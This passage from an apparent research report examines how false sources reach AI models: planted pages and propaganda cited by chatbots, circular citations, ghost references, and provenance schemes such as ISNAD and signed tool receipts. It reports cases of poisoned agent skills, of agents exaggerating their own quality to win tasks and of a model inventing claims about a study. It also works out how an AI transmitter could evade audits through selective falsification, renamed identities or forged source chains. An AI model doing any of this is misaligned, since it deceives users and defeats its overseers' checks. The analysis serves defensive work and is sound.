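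Other researchers then cited the work in a peer-reviewed journal and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made chatbots more likely to treat it as real, but she gives no measurements. In March 2026 the journal Cureus retracted a paper on darkened skin around the eyes. Its notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), cites three irrelevant references as the reason, "including one reference to a fictitious disease". The paper's authors disagreed with the decision.

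A manufactured source typically gains support in four steps.

1. Somebody publishes a document containing the claim.
2. A search engine or web crawler indexes it.
3. Other writers or programs repeat the claim, with or without naming the document.
4. A reader who looks the claim up finds several documents that agree.

A manufactured source can spread through a chain of citations, with web pages in place of scholars. Only the first author has to lie, because the others may not have read what they cite. This must have happened with bixonimania, since anyone who read the methods section would have seen the clues that it was fake and not cited it. A serious forger would leave out such clues, so this case shows how little checking takes place but not how well careful checking would work.

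### How often does a planted page get through?

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, measured this with 56 false stories about *data voids*, subjects on which the web has little or no reliable content. They published one page for each story and, after 25 days, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each one in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. Of the 504 answers, 31% used, cited or listed the planted page. The choice of website for the page made the most difference.

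| Where the page appeared | Pages | Answers that included it |
|---|---|---|
| A website more than six years old | 20 | 56% |
| A new website, submitted to Google by hand | 21 | 29% |
| A new website, left for search engines to find | 15 | 0% |

Sceptical questions brought up the planted page only slightly less often than neutral ones (28% of the time, compared with 31%). But when the chatbots used the planted content, they added a warning or hedge in 41% of answers to sceptical questions, compared with 16% of answers to neutral ones.

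In April 2026, Liu, Hong and colleagues (*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, 2026) posted articles about an invented concept on nine public platforms that AI search services often cite, including Medium and YouTube, instead of on their own websites. Within a week, eight of ten services had cited at least one article. After a service first cited one, 63% of its answers about the concept cited a planted article, and 32% contained a distinctive detail that the researchers had included as a tracer. For a subject that other people had already discussed, the figures were 19% and 4%. Existing coverage probably offers some protection, but the subjects also differed in other ways.

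The platform again mattered more than the number of pages. In all five matched comparisons, a single article on a frequently cited platform appeared in answers before a similar article elsewhere. The best of the less-cited sites needed 20 articles to appear at all, and a self-hosted blog with 40 articles got no citations within a week.

Planting articles is also cheap. Liu and colleagues paid a commercial service $14 to promote a made-up research topic. The service put up 13 posts on five platforms in 28 minutes, and an AI search service cited one of them within an hour. A single purchase can't give a success rate, but it shows that a forger needs neither technical skill nor much money. Some services also kept citing the researchers' own articles for days after the researchers deleted them.

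### Propaganda for chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish material from pro-Kremlin sources. Meduza (2025) reports that NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, believes the network publishes mainly to influence AI models rather than human readers. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots and found that they repeated the network's falsehoods in 34% of answers. According to Riddle, an online publication about Russia, 56 of the 450 answers linked directly to Pravda sites.

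In a later study with less alarming results, other researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions about Kremlin narratives. According to a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites. The earlier study found a fairly similar rate of links (12%) but far more repetition (34%). Chatbots often link to a false claim to debunk it, so the number of links is a poor measure of how many readers were misled. The choice of questions may explain much of the gap in repetition.

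Guerra and colleagues note that the later study attributed the Kremlin-linked citations to data voids rather than to the volume of propaganda. Their results and those of Liu's team fit that explanation. A propagandist may therefore gain more from one article on a subject that nobody else covers than from thousands on the war in Ukraine. But the problem persists. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported for Euronews in July that chatbots including Gemini had cited an outlet under EU sanctions, in some cases for the claim that Ukraine puts dead soldiers' bodies in meat products.

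DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes how Wikipedia contributors also steadily used the Pravda network's sites as sources. Someone who finds the same claim in an encyclopedia and a chatbot may then count them as two independent sources when both rely on the same one.

### Counting copies as support

In *circular citation*, documents support a claim by citing one another, so a reader who follows the references never reaches independent evidence. An encyclopedia article might cite a news site, a chatbot might repeat the encyclopedia, and a journalist might take the claim from the chatbot. If the encyclopedia's editors then also cite the journalist's article, the claim appears better supported.

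Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested in *LaunderBench* whether models notice when several pages share an origin. They wrote 100 sets of pages about fictional subjects in which the citations for a claim lead back to one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. In 96 matching sets, at least two independent records support the claim. The table shows how often some of the twelve models presented the claim as established.

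| Model | One weak origin | Independent records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% |

The best models did well without rejecting everything, but it is easy to distrust a source that is openly guesswork. When Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style and varied only which page cited which, Sonnet accepted most of the claims that had a single origin. Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus still treated claims with a shared origin very differently from claims with independent origins. GPT-4o-mini accepted 22 of 30 weak claims even with a map of the citations.

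Even the neutral version is easier than a real forgery, because its pages reveal where they got the claim. A forger can omit those citations or give each page a different invented source. In simulations, *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) found that a model that treats such pages as independent grows more overconfident with each one. Matching chains that could all come from one author can justify only limited confidence.

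Long reference lists can also make a search look broader than it was. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) examined 176 questions and found that research agents often relied on a small number of pages written by ordinary users. Sites that host user-written content supplied 17–23% of the pages that three open agents retrieved.

### Invented references that databases list

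A fabricated reference can gain false support without anyone planning it. Suppose a model invents a reference, an author pastes it into a paper, and a journal publishes the paper. Google Scholar lists some works only because they appear in other papers' references, so it may now have an entry for a work that does not exist, and the next person who searches for the title will find that entry.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the study that estimated 147,000 hallucinated citations in 2025, found that citation-only entries have increased steeply since 2024. Editors and moderators remove few of the references that create these entries. An estimated 79% of the non-existent references submitted to the preprint server arXiv got past its moderators. When journals published papers that had first appeared on the biology preprint server bioRxiv, they left in 85% of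 the hallucinated references.

Zhao and colleagues explain in a supplement that they accepted a citation-only entry in Google Scholar as real only if it had at least three citations. Otherwise, a false reference might have passed because Google Scholar had indexed it from the paper they were checking. This rule fails once three authors have copied the same false reference. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay describes a non-existent paper that has 43 citations in Google Scholar and would easily pass.

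Such references existed before language models, and some have innocent origins. *GhostCite* (2026) examined papers from eight computer science conferences and found 603 references that its researchers could not trace to any real work. One, on detecting tampered hardware, appears in Google Scholar only because the same group of researchers keeps citing it. *GhostCite*'s researchers suspect it may be an internal document. They also found a real paper that had been cited 220 times under the wrong title, probably because of a button on OpenReview, a peer-review website, that supplies ready-made citations. Hundreds of citations can therefore repeat a mistake that came from one trusted program.

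Contaminated databases can also hide the growth in fabricated references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the Columbia University audit, which found fabricated references in one paper in 277, searched for each suspect reference in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If a listing in any of the four was enough to clear a reference, the audit would have missed fabricated references that Google Scholar already listed. Biographical dictionaries of hadith transmitters may have the same fault, if their dates came from the chains they are used to check. Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, told Retraction Watch that the contamination "does not go away when the AI gets better".

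### What still gives a manufactured source away?

Fabricators control what their pages contain, but much less of what other people recorded about those pages or failed to record.

| Sign | What an AI could imitate cheaply | Records it does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Shared wording | New styles, lengths and phrasing | Hardly any |
| Shared ownership | Different names and designs | Registration, account and payment records |
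| Publication date | The date printed on the page | Dated copies in web archives |
| No earlier traces | New pages with old dates | Books, archives and databases from before that date |
| Silence from people who should know | Comments from invented experts | Official registers, complete lists, real specialists |

Shared wording is now the least useful sign that sources were manufactured. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) contains instructions for making a model present one false conclusion in many different documents. Each document must read like its type, such as a forum post or a paper, and the apparent publisher changes too. All the documents keep the same false figures, but honest reports of a single true finding would also share their figures. A capable AI can also read about text-and-chain analysis and write with it in mind.

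Checking who owns the websites helps when somebody runs a whole network of them. It would not have exposed the posts by Liu's team, because different companies own the platforms. Knowing who opened the accounts would be more useful there. The platforms may have a phone number or an identity document on file, but outsiders usually cannot see it. Of the 22 platforms the team tested, 19 had low or medium barriers to opening an account.

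A date printed on a page is only the publisher's claim, so a checker should look for copies that someone else saved. A page dated 2019 that no archive saved before 2026 is suspicious, though archives miss many genuine pages. The timing of a group of pages can also help. Thirteen posts on an unknown subject within 28 minutes look coordinated, but a program could spread them over a year with little extra effort. A forger can also get a genuine early date by publishing now and waiting. Putting a new page on an old website does not give the page a genuine early date, although it did make the chatbots in Guerra's experiment more likely to use the page.

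A lack of earlier traces is most revealing when a claim implies that something existed before it was reported. A disease that had affected dozens of patients should have appeared in medical records or textbooks before the first paper about it. Before publishing, Liu's team asked all ten AI services about their invented concept and searched the web to confirm that nobody had heard of it. A checker can try to repeat that test by searching only material that predates the suspect page. The test is much weaker for news, since true reports of a new event have no earlier traces either. Breaking news was also the most successful kind of planted story in Guerra's experiment.

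A missing record is strongest as evidence of fabrication when someone keeps a list that should be complete. *GhostCite* checked the full proceedings of a 2021 conference and confirmed that a paper cited as part of them was not there. The bixonimania papers would have failed a similar check, because their authors' university appears in no register. The same reasoning exposed Abu Isma's forged hadiths, but a forger can avoid the test by choosing a subject for which nobody keeps a list.

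### Did the AI make its own source?

When outsiders plant a source, the AI that cites it is one of their targets, and an honest record of what it read can help investigators find who planted it. But an AI that made the source itself could write the page to support its exact claim, and its answer and source would then agree because it wrote both.

Researchers do not appear to have documented a case in which an AI system published a page on its own initiative and then cited it as independent support. In every planted-falsehood experiment described here, people chose the falsehood and decided to publish it. The experiments show that much of the work can be automated. ChatGPT drafted the articles for Liu's team, and the team's software could publish posts and check whether they appeared in AI search services' answers. But people edited the articles and opened the accounts. None of these experiments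 let the system under test publish anything, so they cannot show how often a system would do so if it could.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which the model Fable 5 gave a researcher accurate tables of results along with three unsupported claims about the study's design. The researcher noticed inconsistencies in the model's account, challenged them and checked the source documents, and the model then admitted that it had made the claims up. This resembles an unsupported citation more than a manufactured source, because the files were real and the model had misdescribed them.

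A model could also cite its own invention by accident. It might invent a reference that an author includes in a published paper and Google Scholar then lists, and later find that listing in a search. Zhao and colleagues warn that new models may also learn false references from published papers during training. There is good evidence that invented references get into papers and that databases then list them, but nobody seems to have followed one all the way back to the model that invented it.

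A system usually can't make a source for a particular claim until it learns which claim needs support. An archived copy of the source from before the task began is therefore good evidence that the system did not make it for that task. However, an outsider could have planted the source earlier, or the system could have predicted the question and made the source in advance.

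## Does grading each step of an AI pipeline work?

Grading each step of an AI pipeline can expose a step that makes random mistakes, if someone audits enough of its work. In the fullest test so far, the system served no corrupted claims, but it served only about one claim in twenty. The test doesn't show how well grading would work against a step that behaves well until it has a good grade, comes back under a new name, or writes its own source chain.

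The system is ISNAD, the hadith-based framework that Raja published in July 2026 to keep errors out of knowledge bases that AI agents compile from documents.

### How ISNAD decides what to serve

ISNAD stores a chain with every claim. The chain lists the original source, the scraper (the program that extracted the text), each model that rewrote it, and any human contributor, with times and exact version numbers. A chain with an unrecorded step cannot rate higher than "weak".

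A registry grades each transmitter as reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected. It gives a separate grade for each subject, because a model that is precise about historical dates may be poor at quantum mechanics. The evidence for each grade comes from tests, audits, human reviews, and cases where other chains confirmed or contradicted the transmitter. Raja distinguishes precision, which is how often a transmitter makes mistakes, from integrity, which includes whether an outsider can manipulate the transmitter. A new version of a model starts with no grade, but this rule fails if a provider changes a model without changing its version number.

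Under the weakest-link rule, a chain gets the grade of its worst transmitter. Raja makes an exception for AI models that rewrite text. A scraper can only lose or damage information, whereas a model may use what it learned in training to correct an earlier error, or may wrongly replace a correct statement. A model can therefore raise a chain's grade, but only if corroboration supports the correction, and never above the model's own grade.

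Corroboration can also upgrade a claim with a weak chain. The supporting chain must not share a transmitter, model family or original source with the weak one. Raja limits how far a claim can rise and requires at least one supporting chain to reach a minimum grade, so weak chains cannot upgrade one another, however many there are.

A separate program, the *content critic*, compares the claim with the rest of the knowledge base and labels it consistent, contradicted, or undetermined. ISNAD combines this label with the chain's grade to decide whether to serve the claim to users, hold it for human review, or quarantine it.

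| Chain | Content consistent | Content contradicted | Content unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: complete, all transmitters reliable | Serve | Review | Serve with a caveat |
| Good: complete, but a transmitter is ungraded or middling | Serve with a caveat | Review | Review |
| Weak: a weak transmitter or a gap | Hold and seek corroboration | Quarantine | Review |
| Fabricated: a rejected transmitter | Reject, and quarantine the transmitter | Reject, and quarantine the transmitter | Reject, and quarantine the transmitter |

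### The momentum of a photon

Raja illustrates the process with the claim that a photon's momentum is *p* = *h*/*λ*, where *h* is Planck's constant and *λ* is the wavelength. The claim comes from an openly licensed physics textbook whose publisher is trusted in ISNAD. A scraper with a good record extracts the text. A model then analyses the text and writes the entry, but the model has no grade because its version changed recently. The chain is complete but contains an ungraded transmitter, so it rates as good.

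The content critic finds a page in the knowledge base that gives momentum as *p* = *mv*, mass times velocity, without qualification. A photon has no mass, so the two formulas conflict. When a source chain is good but its claim contradicts the knowledge base, the claim goes to a human reviewer. The reviewer recognises that one formula belongs to classical physics and the other to quantum physics, and adds a qualification to both pages. The decision also counts as evidence in grading the model.

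The chain's grade hardly matters in this example. The content critic found the problem, a person solved it, and ISNAD would have sent the claim to review even if the chain had been sound. Raja does, however, consider a contradiction in a sound chain the most valuable kind to examine.

An earlier prototype found 19 contradictions in physics textbooks, and Raja confirmed them all. But in each one, as in the photon case, both statements were correct in their own domain, so the exercise didn't show that the method could find a false statement.

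### A test with random faults

For the main test, Raja extracted 20,000 claims from two series of physics textbooks and corrupted some of them by rule, with faults such as swapped digits, reversed signs, wrong units and missing negations. Each claim passed through one of two simulated scrapers and one of two simulated models, each with its own fault rate. ISNAD used 30% of the claims to work out the grades, and Raja evaluated it on the other 14,001. The table shows the grades it reached across 50 combinations of subject and test run.

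| Transmitter | Designed fault rate | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Newer scraper | 1% | Reliable in all 50 |
| Better model | 2% | Acceptable in all 50 |
| Worse model | 15% | Rejected in 49, weak in 1 |
| Older scraper | 18% | None |

ISNAD recovered three of the four grades without access to the list of faults. It quarantined all 4,057 claims that had passed through a rejected transmitter, or 29% of the claims in the evaluation.

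Most of the quarantined claims were probably intact. The worse model left 85% of claims intact and even the older scraper left 82%, so at least about 70% of the quarantined claims should have come through both steps correctly. Ibn Mahdi kept the reports of transmitters who were mostly right, so he would not have discarded everything from a transmitter with this record.

The older scraper had the highest fault rate but never received a grade. Raja attributes this to the scraper handling too few of the claims used for grading. Grading by subject makes this problem more likely, because four transmitters and five subjects require twenty grades, each with its own evidence.

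However, the explanation is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Raja describes choosing between the two scrapers at random with equal probability. If the models were also split evenly, about 17% of claims would be corrupted, which is close to the 16% error rate in a comparison that served nearly everything. The older scraper therefore doesn't seem to have been rare. But an even split would also have sent about 7,000 of the evaluated claims through the worse model, far more than the 4,057 that ISNAD quarantined. Because the paper's figures are inconsistent, it is unclear why the system missed its worst transmitter.

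### No errors, but hardly any answers

ISNAD served no corrupted claims. But in the main comparison, its *coverage*, the share of claims it served, never exceeded 4.8%, or roughly 670 claims. Raja had planned to compare its error rate with a simpler system's at the same coverage, starting at 20%, but ISNAD could not reach that level.

The simpler system chose claims by a confidence score, and about 16% of the claims it served were corrupted. It was a weak baseline because Raja's software calculated the scores before inserting the faults, so the scores could not reflect the faults. Raja accepts that the experiment does not show that ISNAD is better at equal coverage.

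The simulated human reviewer, who never made a mistake, may also explain much of the perfect record. Raja attributes the low coverage to the content critic, which mostly compared words and found most claims unverifiable. Claims with good chains then had to wait for review, which limited coverage to about the share of claims the reviewer could handle. If that is right, the reviewer approved most of what ISNAD served, and the absence of errors is weak evidence for the grading. But Raja's explanation doesn't fit the main comparison well, because coverage stayed at 4.8% even when the reviewer could handle half of all claims.

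Another table in the paper shows coverage of 7.1% to 10% in a test of how much bad evidence ISNAD should require before it lowers a grade. In this test, ISNAD recovered at most two of the four grades, not three. Stricter settings gave lower coverage, but the paper does not explain why even the strictest did better than the 4.8% in the main comparison. On the page for version 2.0.7 of the software, ISNAD's *Isnād–Rijāl Framework*, Raja reports that giving transmitters grades in advance raised coverage from about 5% to about 10%. This is a likely reason for the difference, though Raja doesn't connect it to the two tables.

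The ISNAD 2.0.0 page gave a much higher figure, about 50% coverage with a working content critic, but the paper doesn't repeat it. A critic that approves more claims may also approve more errors. The October 2026 status page for ISNAD 3.2 reports that a critic using a language model approved no errors in a 60-case test, but passed 39.1% of the corrupted content as consistent in a separate experiment. If those corrupted claims arrived through good chains, ISNAD would serve them with only a caveat.

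Raja tested corroboration separately, because the two textbook series had too few claims in common. ISNAD upgraded the claim in all 603 pairs of matching sentences from the ordinary and Simple English Wikipedias, and in all 104 pairs from two physics textbooks. It also correctly made no upgrade in eight control cases. This shows that the rule runs as designed, but not that the upgrades were justified. In a sample of the Wikipedia pairs, only 65% clearly stated the same fact. Raja also notes that people often write Simple English articles by simplifying the ordinary ones, in which case the two are not independent.

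### Scoring reports and transmitters together

A year before ISNAD, *Crowdsourced Information Authentication* (Ghriss, 2025) proposed another model based on hadith criticism. The model treats transmitters as points in a network and chains as paths between them. Transmitters with good scores raise the scores of their reports, and authentic reports raise the scores of their transmitters. The calculation repeats until the scores settle.

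In Ghriss's example, a report urging people to seek knowledge even in China has two chains. One runs through Ali and Bob, the other through Ali and Carol. Before the calculation starts, Ali has a reliability of 0.9, Bob 0.6 and Carol 0.5. By the weakest-link rule, the chains score 0.6 and 0.5. They have three links between them and share one, so the model discounts the lower-scoring chain by a third:

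- The combined score is 0.6 + (2/3 × 0.5), or about 0.93.
- To keep scores below 1, the model divides this by itself plus a constant, here 0.5. The report's authenticity is 0.93/1.43, or about 0.65.

Ali and Carol also transmitted a report that Muhammad used a compass for prayer. Experts gave its content a score of zero, so its authenticity is zero too. When the scores stop changing, Carol has a reliability of 0.10. Ali and Bob both have 0.21, even though Bob had no part in the false report.

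The numbers depend heavily on two constants that Ghriss chose by hand. With smaller constants, Bob's score rises to 0.81 after the first round instead of falling. Ghriss proves that a stable set of scores always exists, but the calculation is guaranteed to reach one only if the constants are large enough. The presentation includes no test on real reports or AI output.

Many unreliable transmitters can give a forged report a high authenticity score in this model. Suppose a forger invents 67 names, each with a reliability of only 0.1, and each claims to have heard the same invented report from Ali. Suppose also that experts find nothing wrong with the content. With the constants from the example, the first chain adds 0.1 and each of the others adds two-thirds of that, for a total of 4.5. The report's authenticity is then 4.5/5, or 0.9. A single chain of people with a reliability of 0.9 would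 give only 0.64. In the next step, the model raises each invented name's reliability from 0.1 to 0.45 for having transmitted a report with such a high score.

Like HadithRank, the model can discount shared links only if the chains name them. ISNAD's minimum grade for corroboration would exclude these 67 names, but it would not stop a forger who had built up a good record for one of them.

### Grades that agents give themselves

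Agents that compete for work have a reason to exaggerate their quality. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) simulated ten agents, three of which overstated their quality by 0.35 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. A router, the program that assigns each task to an agent, chose agents in one of three ways.

| How the router chose | Average quality of the work |
|---|---|
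| By the quality each agent claimed | 0.55 |
| At random | 0.68 |
| By each agent's true quality | 0.95 |

Relying on the agents' claims was worse than choosing at random because the three exaggerators claimed the highest scores and got every task. Prakash calls this the "provenance paradox". Self-reported scores did worse than chance in only 10 of 36 variations of the simulation, mostly when at least 30% of the agents exaggerated heavily.

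The 0.95 came from giving the router perfect information, so it shows how much accurate grades would be worth, not that anyone can obtain them. Prakash also ran ten tasks with three versions of Claude. The weakest, which could write only one or two sentences, had the highest claimed quality and got every task when the router relied on claims. The average score was then 8.90 out of 10, compared with 9.30 both for random choice and for sending every task to the best model. In this small test, accurate grades were therefore no better than chance. Prakash's earlier paper, *LDP* (2026), similarly found that accurate information about who produced each contribution and how confident they were did not significantly improve the combined answers, but inaccurate information made them worse.

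ISNAD uses audits and grades that its operator assigns instead of self-reported grades, so its chain grades depend on the operator's judgment. According to the status page for version 3.2, a fake publisher can still get a high chain grade if the operator has marked it as reliable.

### Isnad chains for agent skills

AI agents had proposed chains of this kind six months before Raja's paper, on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Many of the agents there ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets users install *skills*, which are files of instructions for particular tasks. On 30 January 2026, an agent called eudaemon_0 warned that a scan of 286 skills had found one that was described as a weather tool but stole passwords and keys. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces the text of the warning.

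The post called for four protections: signed skills, "isnad chains" showing who wrote, audited and vouched for each skill, a list of the permissions each skill needs, and community security scans. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) traces the idea of isnad chains to AI-Noon, an assistant to a Muslim household in Singapore, which had described hadith chains on the site the day before. In a later exchange about how many of the site's agents ran on the same model, eudaemon_0 wrote that if every narrator is the same scholar, "the chain doesn't add corroboration — it just adds length."

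In early February, researchers at the security company Repello AI traced 335 malicious skills to a single campaign, according to Live in the Future's *335 Poisoned Skills, 300,000 Exposed Agents*. Whoever controls hundreds of skills could probably also create accounts to vouch for them. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), OpenClaw now has an approval process for installing skills and verifies the provenance of those on its marketplace, ClawHub.

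A good audit can also go out of date. The *ISNAD Security Model*, counterspec's plan for a separate project also called ISNAD, describes a "time-bomb" attack in which someone publishes a harmless skill, waits for auditors to approve it, and then releases a malicious update. The plan ties each approval to one exact version, so every update needs a new audit. Raja's framework resets a model's grade for the same reason.

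### How a transmitter could game its grade

Raja designed ISNAD for parts that cooperate, and explicitly left out collusion among agents and cryptographic attestation (mathematical proof that a record is authentic). But a capable AI system could be one of the transmitters, and might know how the grading works.

The faults in Raja's test were random, so a transmitter's past errors were a good guide to its future ones. This doesn't hold if the transmitter chooses its errors. Suppose an auditor checks 30 of the 1,000 claims that a model has handled. If the model corrupts 15% of claims at random, the auditor has a less than 1% chance (0.85³⁰) of finding nothing wrong. If it falsifies only five carefully chosen claims, the chance is about 86%. The model would be 99.5% accurate overall, better than any transmitter in Raja's test. If it could also predict which claims the auditor would check, the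 auditor would never catch it.

A transmitter can also earn its reputation on easy work. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied routers that keep a separate score for each skill but draw on an agent's record in related skills when they have little evidence. The score is a weighted average. If an agent has one perfect result in an easy skill and no results in the skill that matters, its score is (*w* × 1)/*w*, or 1, where *w* is the easy skill's weight. Reducing the weight doesn't help because it cancels out. In a pool of agents where separate scores for each skill were worth keeping, an attacker with this kind of record took over the routing. The router's shortfall from the best possible choice of agent rose from 0 to 0.94, out of a maximum of 1.

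The attacker's record in the easier skill is real, so verifying it doesn't help. Xia and Wang's best defence is to ignore an agent's record in related skills unless there is some direct evidence of the skill that matters, which makes the attack harder but still possible. ISNAD avoids this attack by grading each subject separately, but it then needs evidence in every subject. An operator who filled the gaps with grades from other subjects would bring the weakness back.

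A transmitter with a bad record can abandon its name and start again, which *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) calls whitewashing. The decision table in Raja's paper would reward this. ISNAD rejects every claim from a rejected transmitter, but it can still rate a chain with an ungraded transmitter as good, and it would then serve the chain's claims with a caveat if they were consistent with the knowledge base. A rejected model could get this treatment by changing its version number. In version 3.2, an ungraded transmitter makes the whole chain weak, so its claims go to review. This closes the loophole but also delays claims from honest newcomers.

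The threat of exclusion is also weaker when forgers can easily get new names. In the earlier example, a forger gained 10 by succeeding and lost 100 by getting caught, so forgery was worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught was below one in eleven. If a caught forger loses only 1, the amount needed to get a new name, forgery is worthwhile until that chance reaches ten in eleven. Version 3.2's permanent penalties for dishonesty apply only to the name used at the time. A probation period makes replacing a name somewhat harder, but *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that many agents edit, describes waiting time as a weak barrier to patient adversaries.

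In a *Sybil attack*, one party uses many identities at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a scenario in which a single agent registers several identities that vouch for one another, to look like a business partner with many satisfied customers. Xia and Wang cite a 2005 proof that a reputation system cannot rule out such attacks if it treats all participants alike. A system can avoid this limit by trusting some participants in advance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tying every agent to a verified person or organisation, so that others can see which agents belong together.

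Another defence is to make false reputations expensive. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rated providers of services to AI agents by following payments from buyers the user already had reason to trust. It used records of 66 million payments and simulated attackers. Manipulating the ratings cost 20% of the buyers' total spending and was about 23 times as hard as with a standard method. However, the payments averaged only about nine cents, so 20% of a buyer's spending may not be much money.

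A transmitter that writes its own chain can rely on other transmitters' good records instead of its own. Suppose an agent invents a claim and records that it came from a respected textbook through a reliable scraper, leaving itself out. Every transmitter listed in the chain is reliable, so the chain rates as sound. ISNAD would serve the claim if it was consistent with the knowledge base, or serve it with a caveat if the content critic could not check it. An honest chain with one ungraded model would get a lower grade. A chain with a gap cannot rate above weak, so the agent also has a reason to invent any missing steps, as hadith transmitters did.

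ISNAD's logs can reveal many later changes to a record, but according to the status page for version 3.2, they cannot expose a forger who rebuilds the whole chain. Signed records could make such a forgery harder, depending on who controls the signatures. Asking the transmitter named in the chain also helps. On 4 February 2026, an agent on Moltbook called SHAKEAI announced that eudaemon_0 had adopted its principles. According to Lewis, eudaemon_0 was monitoring the site and denied this six minutes later. A textbook or a scraper cannot deny a false attribution, so a checker would need the publisher's copy of the textbook or a scraper log that the agent could not edit.

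## What can be checked when the AI can write the chain itself?

When an AI can write its own chain of sources, a checker needs evidence that somebody else made or that anyone can reproduce. A signed receipt from the website an AI visited can prove which page it received and when, but not that the page is true or that the AI relied on it. Anyone can check a mathematical proof or a calculation without knowing where it came from, but this works for few claims about history or the natural world. For the rest, the checker has to turn to archives, authors or auditors, which takes longer and covers far fewer claims.

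### Who holds the key?

An *attested record* is one that a party other than the AI made and protected against later change. Most use a few standard tools. A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters a single character. A *digital signature* shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved a particular piece of data. An *append-only log* is a list that accepts new entries and has a published fingerprint, which stops matching if anyone changes or deletes an old entry.

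The simplest arrangement gives the signing key to the *runtime*, the program that runs the model and carries out its requests. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the runtime performs each search the model requests, then signs a receipt that lists the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and hashes of the request and the output. The model has no access to the key. If the model's answer reports five emails and the receipt records three, the runtime can flag the sentence.

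Basu tested this on 1,800 simulated answers, 1,200 of which contained a planted falsehood. The system caught 91% of the falsehoods and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean answers. It caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened. Looking up the receipts should expose all of these, so the misses probably occurred when the system matched the model's sentences to receipts. That step relies partly on the model labelling its own claims. Basu acknowledges that a model trained to deceive could label its guesses as tool output, although it still could not produce a receipt for a search it never made.

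*Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a similar design in which the software cannot sign the model's own prose. This is a sensible precaution because a signature on the model's account of its work could make that account look verified.

Both designs protect the user from the model, but not from whoever operates the runtime and can use its key. In Basu's system, the same secret key makes and checks the signatures, so an outsider who could verify a receipt could also forge one.

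Signatures from AI companies have a similar limit. Anthropic signs blocks of Claude's written reasoning so that its servers can recognise them when a customer's program sends them back. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), such signatures let the provider confirm that nobody altered the record, but do not let a third party verify where it came from. The signature also cannot show that the reasoning is an honest account of how Claude reached its answer.

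### One retrieval, step by step

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes giving the key to the service that receives the agent's request. Suppose an agent asks a journal's server for an article. With Figuera's protocol, Sello, the retrieval and the later check would go as follows.

1. The agent sends its request with an authorization token. The token contains a public encryption key belonging to the agent's owner, and the token's issuer has signed it so that the agent cannot substitute another key.
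2. The journal's server verifies the token and returns the article.
3. The server writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and hashes of the request and the article.
4. The server encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, and signs the result with the journal's own key.
5. The server sends the signed receipt to a public log. The log records when it arrived and returns a proof that it is there.
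6. Later, the owner searches the log for receipts that carry the hash of the agent's token.
7. The owner verifies the log's proof, looks up the journal's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the receipt.
8. The owner hashes the copy of the article that the agent supplied and compares the result with the hash in the receipt.

If everything matches, someone with the journal's key had stated, by the time in the log, that the server returned exactly this article in reply to this request. The article could still be wrong. The agent could also have ignored it and answered from memory, and the receipt would look the same.

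Creating and verifying receipts takes very little computing time. Figuera measured about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 to verify one, not counting the time to send it to a public log. An owner could verify 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. The main obstacle is adoption, because services gain little by signing receipts for other people's agents. Figuera reports that no services had adopted Sello as of May 2026.

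A *web proof* can work without the website's cooperation. An ordinary encrypted connection assures the visitor that the right site is answering, but the visitor also holds the session keys and could use them to fabricate a transcript. In the method that *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes, the agent therefore opens the connection jointly with a second party, the notary. Neither can complete it alone, and only the agent can read the page. The notary then signs a sealed fingerprint of the session. The agent reveals the parts it chooses, and the checker compares them with the notary's signature and the site's public key.

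*Binding Agent ID* (2025) says a web proof prevents the agent from substituting different data, claiming that the data came from another server, or altering the data after decrypting it. This assumes that the notary is not working with the agent. But the agent chooses what to reveal, so it could show a sentence that supports its claim and withhold a retraction in the next sentence. Anyone can put up a website, so an AI could also get a valid web proof for a page it had fabricated.

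### Stolen keys and false input

Attackers have already obtained valid signatures for malicious software. SLSA (2026), the project behind a standard for recording which code and build process produced a program, describes one such attack on TanStack, a set of tools for web developers. The attacker got code into TanStack's automated build process, copied a login token from the machine's memory, and used it to publish 84 malicious packages. Each package had a valid signed record that named the correct code repository and build process.

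Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a similar attack on 1 June 2026. An attacker took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account, bypassed code review, and had Red Hat's own build system publish at least 32 infected packages, which together averaged about 80,000 downloads a week. The signed records were accurate because the packages did come from that build system.

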